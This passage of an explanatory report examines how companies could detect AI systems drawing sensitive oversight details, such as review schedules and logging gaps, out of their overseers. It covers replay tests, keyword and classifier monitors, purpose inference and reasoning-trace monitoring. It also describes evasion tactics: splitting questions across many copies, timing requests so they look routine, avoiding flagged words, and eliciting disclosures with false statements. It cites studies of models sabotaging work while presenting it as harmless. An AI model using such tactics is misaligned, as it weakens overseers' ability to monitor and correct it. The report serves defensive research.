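
Graves notes that investigators can pause, copy and question a model in ways that no human officer would permit. Replay may be the most useful of these for investigating elicitation. After a suspicious chat between two people, investigators have only the words, but with an AI system they can restore the conversation to an earlier point, change one fact and run it again many times, as AISI did with the July attack.

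For instance, they could add a line to Tom's calendar naming a colleague to receive the summary, then replay the agent's exchange with Ines. An honest agent would then have no need to ask who should get it. If the agent still brought up who reads the logs in 60 of 100 replays, the summary was probably not the reason for its question.

A replay has to include whatever prompted the original attempt, such as the hidden goal in the configuration, the web page with an outsider's instructions, or the agent's notes from earlier chats. If investigators leave that out, a compromised system will look safe.

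Developers can also test a copy of a model without alerting the original. The risk of alerting Ames slowed the CIA's investigation of him. In late 1990, investigators wanted to give him a polygraph but waited for his routine test the following April. Developers can examine a model's internal activity too, which has no human equivalent. However, a good result on such tests can lower people's guard, as Ames's polygraph result did.

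The kinds of evidence that exposed Ames and Hanssen will often be missing with an AI system. A model has no salary, so investigators can't look for spending beyond it. If an outsider has planted a goal or hidden instructions in the model, the information still has to reach that outsider, and investigators may find a message or a connection to an unfamiliar server. But if the system elicits a fact for its own task, nothing needs to leave the company, and no foreign service will have a file on the system that investigators could buy. They then have only the record of its conversations and any change in its behaviour after it gets an answer. Marked information is therefore more important than it is with human spies, who usually leave other traces.

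The other large difference is scale. Ames could question only the people around him, one conversation at a time, while an AI system can talk to all five overseers at once through separate copies. Suppose a monitor flags any conversation with three or more questions about logging. Forty copies that ask one question each will never trigger it, and each copy will stay close to its own baseline. To detect this, the monitor has to count questions across all copies of the system.

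Forty answers from forty separate conversations are of little use unless something combines them. A company can make combining them harder by not giving the copies of an AI a shared memory, but that may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents used an internal software store to leave each other messages. Reviewers would need to read what the copies leave for one another as well as what they write to people.

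## Detecting elicitation from the wording of messages

A company that pools everything an AI system writes to its overseers soon has more text than anyone can read, so software has to screen it first. The simplest such software is a surface monitor, which judges messages by surface features such as keywords. Researchers designed most existing surface monitors to catch scammers in email, text messages and chat. They did not test any of the systems described below on an assistant questioning its overseers, so the results give only a rough idea of how well surface monitors would detect elicitation by an assistant.

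### From message to alert

A surface monitor splits a conversation into messages, and often into sentences. It then looks for requests and for sensitive types of data, such as passwords or dates of birth, and scores the tone, for instance by counting words that convey urgency. It combines the results into one score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real attempts but also flags more innocent conversations.

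*SEADer++* (Lansley, Mouton and colleagues, 2020) gives each dialogue three scores between 0 and 1. The link score comes from a service that rates the reputation of websites. The spelling score is 1 − e^(−0.5x), where x is the number of misspelled words, so one mistake scores 0.39 and five score 0.92. The intent score uses a list of 48 security words, such as "credentials" and "database", and a list of pressure words, such as "need" and "urgent". Each security word counts for 2 and each pressure word for 1, and the score is 1 − e^(−0.4y), where y is the total. A classifier trained on labelled dialogues then combines the three scores into a verdict.

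The table applies the intent formula to three messages that a coding assistant might send.

| Message | Security words | Pressure words | Intent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's urgent, I need the database password." | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| "I need the database password to finish the migration." | 2 | 1 | 0.86 |
| "They have to be, since someone reads every line before a release." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second message could easily be an honest request, but it scores nearly as high as the first. The third is the false statement that led Marta to reveal how much of the assistant's activity people review.

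Some systems use more than a word list to measure pressure. *Utilizing Convolutional Neural Networks and Word Embeddings for Early Stage Recognition* describes a neural network for detecting sentences that use any of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, which include authority, scarcity and reciprocation. Such a network could detect flattery, or a secret shared to get one in return, even when the message contains no listed word.

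### Recognising sensitive data

Many surface monitors depend on recognising sensitive data, and tools differ greatly in how well they do this. Zhan and colleagues counted disclosures with NuExtract, a language model trained to extract specified kinds of information from free text. They also tried Presidio, a Microsoft tool that predates large language models, and compared both with the researcher's hand coding. Agreement with the researcher, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82 for NuExtract and 0.32 for Presidio.

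Kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two coders read 100 messages and each marks 10 as containing personal data. If each picked 10 at random, they would agree on about 82 messages, mostly ones that neither marked. If 8 of their marks coincide, they agree on 96 messages and kappa is (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.78. If only 4 coincide, they still agree on 88 messages, but kappa falls to 0.33.

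A monitor built on Presidio would therefore have a poor record of what people had disclosed, however good its later steps were. NuExtract's result is much better, though it relies on a single human coder. Zhan and colleagues also needed the tool only to compare groups of chatbots, so errors on individual dialogues mattered less than they would for a monitor that raises alerts about individual conversations.

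Neither tool would automatically recognise the sensitive information an overseer holds. Zhan and colleagues drew their categories of personal information from privacy laws and standards, and Marta's remark about the review rate would probably fit none of those categories. A company would first have to decide which facts about its monitoring are sensitive, then write its own categories to cover them.

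### From forbidden topics to trained classifiers

Early systems relied on lists of forbidden topics. Lansley and colleagues describe a 2016 method that used a manually written list of verb–noun pairs, which an organisation was supposed to base on its security policies. In *Catch me, Yes we can!* (2018), Kim, Song and colleagues generated such a list automatically by comparing 100,000 phishing emails with 100,000 ordinary emails from the energy company Enron and keeping the commands typical of phishing.

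The system identifies questions and commands and ignores all other sentences. It reduces a command such as "Please reset the router" to the pair "reset, router" and checks whether the pair is on the list. It also recognises some commands that are phrased politely, such as "You should go home". For each question, it searches a database of private facts and treats the question as inappropriate if it finds an answer.

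Kim and colleagues tested the system on 87,048 other phishing emails and an equal number from Enron. It detected 65% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 16% of the Enron emails. They examined 100 of the false alarms, and 97 came from listed commands with everyday uses, such as "call me". They also examined 100 phishing emails that the system had missed, 79 of which were only the start of a longer exchange, in which the sender told a story and invited a reply.

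Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their system detects only the final request, not the conversation that prepares for it. They argue that it is still useful because the attacker must eventually ask for something. This assumption is reasonable for phishing but fails for elicitation, as when Scharff learned what the white tracers meant without asking for anything.

*Detecting Asks in Social Engineering Attacks* (Dorr, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) describes a system meant to identify what the sender of a message is asking for. It distinguishes requests to give something, such as money or information, from requests to do something, such as click a link. It also looks for the loss or gain meant to persuade the recipient. In "I am stuck at the airport. Please help me out by sending $500", it finds a request to do something and a loss. The system uses grammatical rules and classes of verbs, so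 it needs no training data.

On 472 clauses from 20 emails, Dorr and colleagues' system found 30 of 73 requests, a recall of 41%, and raised 15 false alarms. They had made it ignore past and progressive verbs so that it would not mistake "we sent this email" for a request. This rule cut false alarms from 34 to 15, but it also made the system miss 5 more real requests. The test was small, and a linguist produced the answer key by correcting the system's own labels, which may have inflated the results.

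*The Panacea Threat Intelligence and Active Defense Platform* (2020) built this kind of detection into a larger system that replies to suspicious messages. It also added a separate step to determine the attacker's goal, an early move towards purpose monitoring.

Researchers also trained classifiers on whole dialogues. On 147 labelled dialogues, the best version of SEADer++ was right 69% of the time. When Lansley and colleagues added 600 harmless customer-support tweets, accuracy rose to 92.5%. Much of that rise came from the large share of harmless entries in the enlarged set, where a program that called every entry harmless would have been right at least 80% of the time. Lansley and colleagues recognised this and also reported the area under the curve, which is the chance that a classifier gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless entry. Their preferred classifier reached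 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Later classifiers used BERT, a language model that represents each word according to its context. Nikolaos Tsinganos and colleagues developed SG-CSE BERT in 2023 to track the state of a conversation, such as what one party has asked for so far. Their CSE-ARS, from 2024, combines five models, each detecting a different factor that helps an attack succeed. Both systems can account for an attack that develops over several messages, which a list of forbidden commands cannot represent.

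### ConvoSentinel

Ai, Kumarage and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs*, moved from judging messages to judging conversations. They used GPT-4-Turbo to generate 1,400 conversations in which someone, such as a recruiter or journalist, approaches a stranger on LinkedIn. Some wanted information for illegitimate purposes, while others had good reasons to ask or did not ask at all. The researchers' detector, ConvoSentinel, has three stages.

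1. A small language model reads each message from the person who made the approach and flags any request for sensitive information.
2. For each flagged message, a second model reads the message with the few messages before it. It also receives the three most similar excerpts from a database of labelled conversations, and judges whether the request is malicious.
3. A third model reads the whole conversation, along with the findings from the first two stages, and gives the verdict.

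To test the second stage alone, Ai and colleagues labelled a conversation malicious if the model had judged more than 20% of its flagged messages malicious. One out of ten would not be enough. An assistant could easily stay below that threshold, because a day's work can include many legitimate requests for access and only one illegitimate one.

The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). They averaged the F1 for malicious conversations with the F1 for benign ones. On 360 test conversations, ConvoSentinel with GPT-4-Turbo as its third stage scored 0.80. GPT-4-Turbo alone scored 0.75, or 0.78 when given two examples.

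The improvement from 0.78 to 0.80 is too small to establish reliably with 360 conversations, and in the recruitment scenario ConvoSentinel did worse, scoring 0.75 against 0.89. The reduction in input text is clearer, as ConvoSentinel's final stage needed 61.5% less than GPT-4-Turbo with two examples. The system was also fairly good early in a conversation, scoring 0.74 after five messages.

The conversations suited a detector that starts from requests, because Ai and colleagues had told the malicious characters to ask for personal information. The characters most often requested dates of birth, full names and identity numbers. Even so, when three people judged whether each of 400 conversations was malicious, they did not always agree. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several coders, was 0.63 overall and 0.89 for the conversations they found clear. A monitor that reads only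 the transcript may therefore sometimes lack the information it needs to give the right answer.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors analyze more of the conversation at once, and many use general-purpose language models. Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, tested several on 1,350 simulated conversations. ConvoSentinel did worse on these conversations than on its original data. They also had people rate how far each malicious attempt succeeded.

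Failed attempts were easier to detect because the attacker often kept asking openly for the information. Partly successful attempts were harder to detect because the attacker had gained some trust but often had not yet received anything sensitive. Kumarage and colleagues conclude that existing detectors rely too heavily on the exchange of sensitive data. A monitor meant to protect overseers is therefore likely to be weakest before the disclosure, when a warning would be most useful.

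SE-OmniGuard divides detection among several language models. One examines the attacker's strategy, another looks for attempts to exploit the target's personality, and a larger model combines the findings. Its developers describe it as a proof of concept, and it requires information about the target's personality in advance. An employer using it would have to keep psychological profiles of its engineers, many of whom would presumably consider that worse than the risk of elicitation.

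*Filter-then-Verify* (2026) takes a less intrusive approach to email. A smaller language model, ModernBERT, reads the current message along with a summary of earlier ones. ModernBERT can process 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, compared with 512 for the original BERT. But the summary could easily omit a passing remark that would make a later message suspicious.

Detection of text-message scams is also moving from single messages to whole conversations. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) and its successor, *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (2026), provide synthetic conversations because classifiers that judge one message at a time miss how a scam develops. Romance scams are the largest category in the expanded dataset, with 1,934 conversations.

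Some of these systems assess purpose as well as surface wording. ConvoSentinel, for example, uses the preceding messages to assess whether a request is malicious, but it has no information about the task or what the requester is authorised to have.

### What surface monitors do well

Surface monitors can be quick to build and run. Checking every message against a word list takes almost no compute. Dorr and colleagues expanded their verb classes in one person-day. In ConvoSentinel's first stage, a small model trained for the task was better than GPT-4-Turbo at spotting requests for sensitive information, with an F1 of 0.89 against 0.78. A company could therefore check every message this way and use monitors that need more compute only on conversations that look suspicious.

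The simpler systems are also easy to audit. An engineer who disputes an alert from a word list can see which words caused it and recalculate the score. Monitors based on language models are harder to audit. Ai and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo generate explanations for ConvoSentinel's verdicts, but they caution that the explanations do not necessarily reflect how the system reached those verdicts.

A surface monitor can work without information about why an AI system makes a request. It treats a request for a password the same way whether someone planted a hidden goal, a web page hijacked the assistant, or the request arose from the task. It is also useful to catch requests made openly, because they often worked in the phone experiment.

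But honest assistants make such requests all the time, so reviewers would soon learn to ignore a monitor that raised an alert for each one.

### What they miss

A request detector can't catch elicitation that contains no request. For example, Kim and colleagues' system would miss a deliberate false statement because it is neither a question nor a command. Feigned ignorance can also be phrased as a statement, as in "I can't work out how anyone keeps up with these logs." Even when phrased as a question, it may not name a sensitive item.

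A monitor that also read the overseer's replies could partly make up for this if its extractor had a category for review arrangements. Once alerted to a disclosure like Marta's, the company could still change the review schedule.

Fluent language models also remove clues that older detectors relied on. Kumarage and colleagues note that traditional attacks can often be recognized by their grammatical errors or implausible stories, while attacks by language models are coherent and fit the context. An assistant that spells perfectly will score zero on SEADer++'s spelling measure, and an engineer typing in a hurry may well score higher. The paper on the expanded smishing dataset also cites research in which language models produced scam transcripts that evaded trained detectors. An AI system that knew which words a monitor counted could avoid them.

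Finally, each message can be harmless by itself, like the agent's five questions in the server example. A monitor looking for the word "log" would flag the questions to Priya and Mei but miss those to Tom, Ines and Jonas. Adding "summary" and "restart" to the list would catch all five, but it would also flag a large share of the ordinary questions an agent has to ask to maintain servers.

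## Judging what a request is for from its context

A word list gives "Could you send me the staging database password?" the same score whether the assistant is migrating that database or correcting spelling mistakes in the help pages. An engineer who knew the task would find the request routine in the first case and odd in the second. A purpose monitor is meant to draw this distinction automatically, so it has to attribute a purpose to software, which may seem to require a theory of machine minds.

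### Intent without a mind

No such theory is needed if an AI system's intent means only the goal that best explains its requests across different situations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take a similar view of beliefs in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On their account, a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it has that belief.

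*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical test of whether an agent intended an outcome. The test is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

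Ward and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. The proposed replay of the server agent's chat with Ines works similarly, because naming a colleague to receive Tom's summary achieves an honest agent's goal.

The test can mislead because editing the situation may change more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized that the instructions were for C-4 until the added sentence named it. Read literally, however, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. Investigators should therefore try several edits before drawing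 a conclusion from a replay.

### What behaviour can reveal

Nobody can observe a purpose, which is an obvious objection to judging one from context. Tschantz, Datta and Wing accept this objection in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), where they consider hospital auditors who must decide why a physician opened a patient's record. The auditor can never be certain, because a physician may do exactly the same things for different purposes.

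Bellot, Richens and Everitt prove a related result for AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). In one of their examples, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Two internal models of how the treatments work would each explain everything the system has done so far, but they favour different treatments for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Someone who has only watched the system cannot tell which treatment it would choose for those patients.

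Smith and colleagues argue that goals are especially hard to attribute to language models. An observer who knows what an animal wants, such as food or safety, can often infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, observers are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. The model may also treat a description of a situation as an invitation to play a role.

These are good reasons not to claim certainty about a system's purpose, but a monitor only needs to judge which of two explanations fits the evidence better, and by how much. Bellot and colleagues find that behaviour narrows the possibilities even when it doesn't leave only one. Tschantz and colleagues point out that an auditor who can't establish why a physician opened a record may still be able to show that no permitted purpose explains the access.

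Goals may be easier to infer than beliefs. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports inferring agents' motivations from their behaviour almost perfectly, but their belief systems with less than 50% accuracy. However, the agents were performing a navigation task, which is very different from an office conversation.

### Weighing a request as evidence

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a request favours one explanation over the other:

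likelihood ratio = P(request, if the system seeks the information for something beyond its task) / P(request, if it is only doing its task)

A ratio of 1 means the request is no evidence either way. To update a probability, the monitor converts it to odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability) and multiplies the odds by the ratio.

Suppose the assistant is trying to get the staging password for something beyond its task in one of every 1,000 conversations. In those conversations, it asks for the password 60% of the time, whatever the task. In the rest, it asks in 50% of migrations, because the stored password has often expired, but in only 1% of help-page jobs, when it has misunderstood something. The table applies these figures to an identically worded request in the two tasks, then adds two more requests. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

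| Request | Ratio, migration | Probability of a hidden purpose | Ratio, help pages | Probability of a hidden purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.10% | – | 0.10% |
| "Could you send me the staging database password?" | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 | 0.12% | 0.6 / 0.01 = 60 | 5.7% |
| "Does the database record who logs in?" | 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.3 / 0.02 = 15 | 47% |
| The first request again, to a second engineer | 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6 | 0.29% | 0.4 / 0.02 = 20 | 95% |

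Even the help-page assistant is probably innocent after one request, but after three it probably isn't. The migration assistant sent the same messages, but there is still almost no reason to suspect it.

The 95% depends heavily on the starting probability. If only one conversation in 100,000 involved a hidden purpose, the same three requests would raise the probability to about 15%. The 95% also depends on treating each request as independent evidence. Suppose innocent help-page assistants usually ask for the password because they mistake that database for the place where the help pages are stored. After such a mistake, the next two requests would be about as likely as in a migration. Their ratios would fall to 1.5 and 1.6, and the final probability would be 13%. A monitor that multiplies ratios without checking for a shared innocent cause will greatly overestimate the probability of a hidden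 purpose.

A careful elicitor could also exploit the calculation by waiting for a task where asking for a password is normal. If it asked in only 2% of help-page jobs, the ratio for the first request would be 2 instead of 60. In a migration, its request would look like any other assistant's, and the monitor would have to rely on other evidence, such as what the assistant did with the password.

Researchers already use language models to estimate such probabilities, in a method called inverse planning. The observer lists the goals an agent might have, estimates how likely the observed actions would be under each goal, and updates the probability of each goal accordingly. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes taking the likelihoods from a language model, and *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*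 (2025) queries the model separately for each hypothesis. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot uses the method to work out what its human partner is trying to build. That partner benefits from being understood, whereas an AI system trying to elicit sensitive information would choose actions that fit an innocent goal.

Many older methods for inferring goals also assume that the agent pursues its goal as well as possible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes such assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. A monitor that made this assumption would treat every needless request as a sign of another goal, even though the agent may be bad at its task. The 1% in the help-page example allows for this kind of mistake.

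### The need-to-know test

The need-to-know test is a quick way to estimate the denominator of the ratio. An assistant that is only doing its task is unlikely to ask for information the task does not require.

The difficulty is deciding what "require" means. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a physician who sends a patient's record and X-ray to his own private practice for a specialised test. He says he needs the test for a diagnosis, but he also profits from it. A rule that allowed only strictly necessary actions would forbid too much. If either of two specialists could make the diagnosis, the physician must choose one, but neither choice is strictly necessary.

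Non-redundancy is a weaker proposed standard. To apply it, the auditor removes one action from a physician's plan and leaves the rest unchanged. If the plan still leads to a diagnosis, the action was redundant. For example, sending a patient's record to a specialist is redundant if an X-ray already shows what is wrong, but not if the diagnosis depends on the specialist.

The same standard works for credentials. A migration might succeed with either a permanent password or a temporary token, so neither is strictly necessary. If the assistant asks only for the token, the request passes because the migration would fail without it, but a request for the password is redundant once the assistant has the token.

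A monitor can also apply the test to what an overseer discloses. To speed up Marta's tests, the assistant did not need to know what share of its sessions the security team reads, so her disclosure fails the test even though the assistant never asked a question. The exchange deserves a closer look, though it doesn't show that the assistant was seeking the figure.

### Contextual integrity

The need-to-know test covers whether a task needs the information, but not whether this system should receive it. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, covers both. It evaluates a flow of information against the norms of the setting, using five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), which applies the theory to document retrieval, stresses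 that all five must fit the norms.

Ines told the server agent that nobody would read the logs while Tom was away. She was the sender, the agent was the recipient, and Tom was the subject. The information was a gap in monitoring, and she shared it to arrange a delivery. A team lead may properly tell a deputy about such a gap, but telling the monitored system is a different flow of information, even if the words are the same.

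*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) distinguishes the need for information from the asker's right to it. The table gives the paper's example of a buyer's home address on an online marketplace, with an equivalent for the staging password.

| Does the activity need it? | May this asker have it? | Home address | Staging password | Share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
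| No | No | Another shopper asks during a chat about laptops | The help-page assistant asks while correcting spelling | No |
| No | Only in another setting | A shopper who works for a courier firm asks during that chat | The migration assistant asks while helping with the help pages | No |
| Yes | No | The marketing team asks after a purchase | The help-page assistant asks while a migration is under way | No |
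| Yes | Yes | The delivery team asks after a purchase | The migration assistant asks during the migration | Yes |

A need-to-know test that checked only whether somebody needed the password would wrongly pass the third row.

### How well language models apply it

Ebead and colleagues simulated all four situations, with one language model playing a person who holds private information and another trying to obtain it. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played both parts, the holders never disclosed the information in the first situation and always did in the fourth. They sometimes shared it wrongly in the second, and more often in the third. The three other models tested also gave information to the wrong person when there was a real need for that information. In one scenario, a student was owed a refund and the billing office needed her bank details, but holders gave the account number to a fellow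 student who asked.

The situations used different stories, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the need. The pattern is still worrying for overseers, because an assistant at work usually encounters real needs, including those of other systems.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks that involved passing on information in applications such as email and calendars. Claude Opus 5 leaked protected information in 32.5% of tasks, the lowest rate, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 94.4%, the highest. In one case, a recruiter asked for an update on a candidate, and GPT-6 Astra included a confidential background check in its message to the hiring manager. The researchers worded the instructions to tempt agents into oversharing without asking them to, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

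The differences between types of information may matter more for a monitor. On average, agents leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time and US social security numbers 29.4% of the time, but booking details 76.5% and personal preferences 84.7%. They protected information that is sensitive almost everywhere much better than information that is sensitive only in context. Most of what an overseer knows about monitoring is sensitive only in context. A model that leaks such details in its own work may also overlook them when it judges someone else's, although Guo and colleagues did not test this.

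A company can improve a model's judgement by telling it the relevant rule. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites CI-Bench, a 2024 test with 44,000 synthetic dialogues and emails, in which models judged information flows markedly better when the norm was explicit. It also describes a form-filling assistant with a separate supervisor model. The supervisor checks each requested field against the elements of contextual integrity, passes on only the approved fields and can refer a doubtful one to the user. A similar supervisor could check an assistant's questions before they reached an engineer, if someone had written rules such as "do not discuss review schedules with the systems under review".

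### Checking authorisation instead

An authorisation check determines whether the system may have the information, whatever its motive. If the migration assistant's permissions cover only the staging database, software can issue the staging password and refuse the production one without estimating any probabilities. The check is also harder to manipulate by persuasion. *Privacy Conductor* argues for enforcing rules outside the language model, because models often break restrictions they have been told to follow.

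Authorisation has the opposite weakness from purpose monitoring, because it blocks forbidden requests even when the motive is innocent and allows permitted requests even when the motive is bad. Hanssen had legitimate access to the FBI's case system and used it to follow the bureau's search for him. Authorisation would probably also allow the five questions that revealed the gap in the server logs, since no rule prevented the agent from asking who should receive a summary.

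An authorisation rule works best when software controls access to the information. A password can stay in a vault that releases it only to approved systems, but an engineer can reveal details of the review schedule in any conversation. For that kind of information, the rule is only an instruction to the engineer unless a monitor also reads the chat.

The two approaches can support each other. If approved systems get their passwords from a vault, an innocent assistant rarely needs to ask a person for one. In the migration example, this might cut the share of innocent assistants that ask from 50% to 2%. If an assistant with a hidden purpose still asked 60% of the time, it would be 30 times as likely to ask as an innocent one, up from 1.2 times. Such an assistant would have no reason to ask for a password it already had from the vault, so the vault mainly helps detect requests for credentials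 outside the assistant's permissions.

### Recognising intent and acting on it

A language model used as a monitor may infer a sender's intent and still ignore it in its answer. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, July 2026) reports evidence of such a gap from conversations in which people shared something they had made, some wanting recognition and others wanting criticism.

Kwon used a surface-matched design, in which both kinds of conversation end with identical words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the sentence before these words differs, with one sender expressing pride in the birdhouse and the other asking for blunt criticism. The conversations covered 60 objects and eight wordings of each intent, and Kwon tested each classifier on wordings it had not seen in training.

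A classifier that counted words was right 46% to 48% of the time, no better than guessing. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, identified the intent every time in all six models tested. Kwon also tried messages that only implied the intent, such as by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio. On these, the probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the word counts, so vocabulary may explain part of the probe's result.

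The models' replies were less reliable. When people wanted recognition, three of the six models offered unwanted feedback 35% to 43% of the time, while the other three did so 7% to 18% of the time. The first three models therefore had the information internally but often didn't use it in their replies.

Kwon compared instructions on only one model, Qwen2.5-3B, and they made a large difference. The model respected the wish for recognition in 65% of its replies without any instruction, 93% when a prompt stated the intent explicitly, and 45% when a vaguer prompt told it to consider what the person was looking for. Results from one small model are weak evidence about monitors, but they suggest asking a monitor whether the task requires a particular password instead of telling it to think about the assistant's intentions.

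Kwon's senders hid nothing, and in the main test they stated what they wanted. The study therefore doesn't show that models would recognise a purpose the sender was trying to conceal. The models in the main comparison were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model also registered the intent and respected it 78% of the time. The surface-matched design would still work for testing purpose monitors. Researchers could give a monitor the same request for a password after two different task descriptions, as in the example above, and check whether its verdict changes.

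### Where the inference goes wrong

A vague task makes almost any question look necessary. An assistant told to "keep the servers healthy" could justify asking for passwords, log settings and the on-call schedule, so the ratio for each would be close to 1. Vague instructions are common. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped its own work, 13% of the time it was to clarify a vague or incomplete request. A monitor can partly avoid the problem by comparing a question with the step the assistant is working on rather than with the whole assignment.

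An elicitor can also supply a reason that makes the information seem necessary. In one simulation by Ebead and colleagues, a farmer and a consultant were planning an irrigation system. The consultant brought up a grant application and said it required the farmer's tax number. Applying for a grant was not part of their task, but the model playing the farmer reasoned that sharing the number was "the most efficient path forward". In another run, with different instructions for reasoning about the decision, the farmer asked why software setup would need the number and kept it private.

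A monitor that learns the task from the conversation would be vulnerable to the same trick. It should instead take the task from the original assignment, or from a person with authority to change it, and check any new need the assistant claims.

Assistants sometimes ask unnecessary questions for harmless reasons. An assistant might ask how the security team reviews logs because the answer would help it write clearer entries, or because its training rewarded asking about the wider setting. The innocent agents in *PersonaCUABench* often asked unnecessary questions too. If a monitor assumes that honest assistants almost never ask such questions, it will set the denominator of the ratio too low and overestimate how suspicious each question is.

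Monitors can also mistake odd behaviour for evidence of bad intent. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers interpreted the apes' signs generously, relied on striking anecdotes and rarely tested simpler explanations. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim may have learned only that making many signs brought food.

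A monitor instructed to look for elicitation could make the same mistake by assessing only how well a request fits a plot. That estimates the numerator of the ratio and ignores the denominator. Ebead and colleagues saw an extreme case when they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to take part in their simulations. In one scenario, a university employee legitimately needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend. The model called the scenario a social engineering attack and refused to write the dialogue.

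Smith and colleagues describe a simple way to test for a habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then play in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit becomes the more likely explanation. Investigators could similarly rerun a conversation in which an assistant asked an odd question, this time first giving it the answer or telling it that the answer is irrelevant. If the assistant still asks, it may only be following a routine. A monitor that had seen the same question in hundreds of innocent conversations would give it a ratio close to 1.

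## Reading purpose from a model's reasoning and internal activity

Investigators can rerun a conversation to see how an AI system behaves when its situation changes, and they can also examine how the system arrived at a particular message. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and all of them perform numerical computations that their developers can record. Graves treats readouts of these computations as a second source of evidence, alongside what the model writes.

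### How a monitor reads a trace

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) defines reasoning-trace monitoring as the use of one language model to inspect another's reasoning and flag what it finds. To look for elicitation, the monitoring model would need the assigned task, the messages and the trace. It would search the trace for any stated aim to learn something from the overseer, then check whether the task explains that aim. If it also quoted the sentence that led to an alert, a person could check its verdict quickly.

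Reading a model's reasoning trace can sometimes resolve a question that the conversation leaves open. When the coding assistant told Marta that someone reads every line of the logs before a release, it could have been mistaken or lying. The table shows three invented traces that might have preceded the remark.

| Trace | What a monitor could conclude |
|---|---|
| "I don't know how much they read. If I overstate it, she'll probably correct me." | The false statement was deliberate, and the assistant wanted the review rate. |
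| "The release checklist mentions a line-by-line check, so the logs have to be complete." | Probably an honest mistake. The monitor can look at the checklist. |
| "Agree about the size of the logs. Keep it friendly." | Nothing either way. |

AISI looked for cheating in its evaluations with a monitor that reads both a model's reasoning and its actions. The monitor labelled individual actions as well as whole runs. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and estimated how much cheating it missed by running it on cases that people had identified by hand. AISI still treats the resulting counts as minimums. A company could develop an elicitation monitor in the same way, but it would need a set of known elicitation cases to check the monitor against.

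### How much the trace adds

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested whether open-weight reasoning models given misleading hints acknowledged a hint's influence in their reasoning, their answer or both. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the influence. For two models, Step-3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, it would have missed more than 90%, although truncated outputs account for a little of Step-3.5-Flash's figure. Acknowledgements that appeared only in the answer were rare, at 0.5%. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

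AISI found a similar gap in sabotage tests. It examined cases where a model's history already contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why the models differed so much.

A monitor without access to the trace might still catch sabotage by inspecting the damaged work. Elicitation leaves only a harmless-looking message, so the trace should be more valuable for detecting it. But neither study tested elicitation, and the percentages may not apply to it. A checker can search for a hint because it is a specific piece of text, but a model may never state its purpose explicitly.

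### What traces leave out

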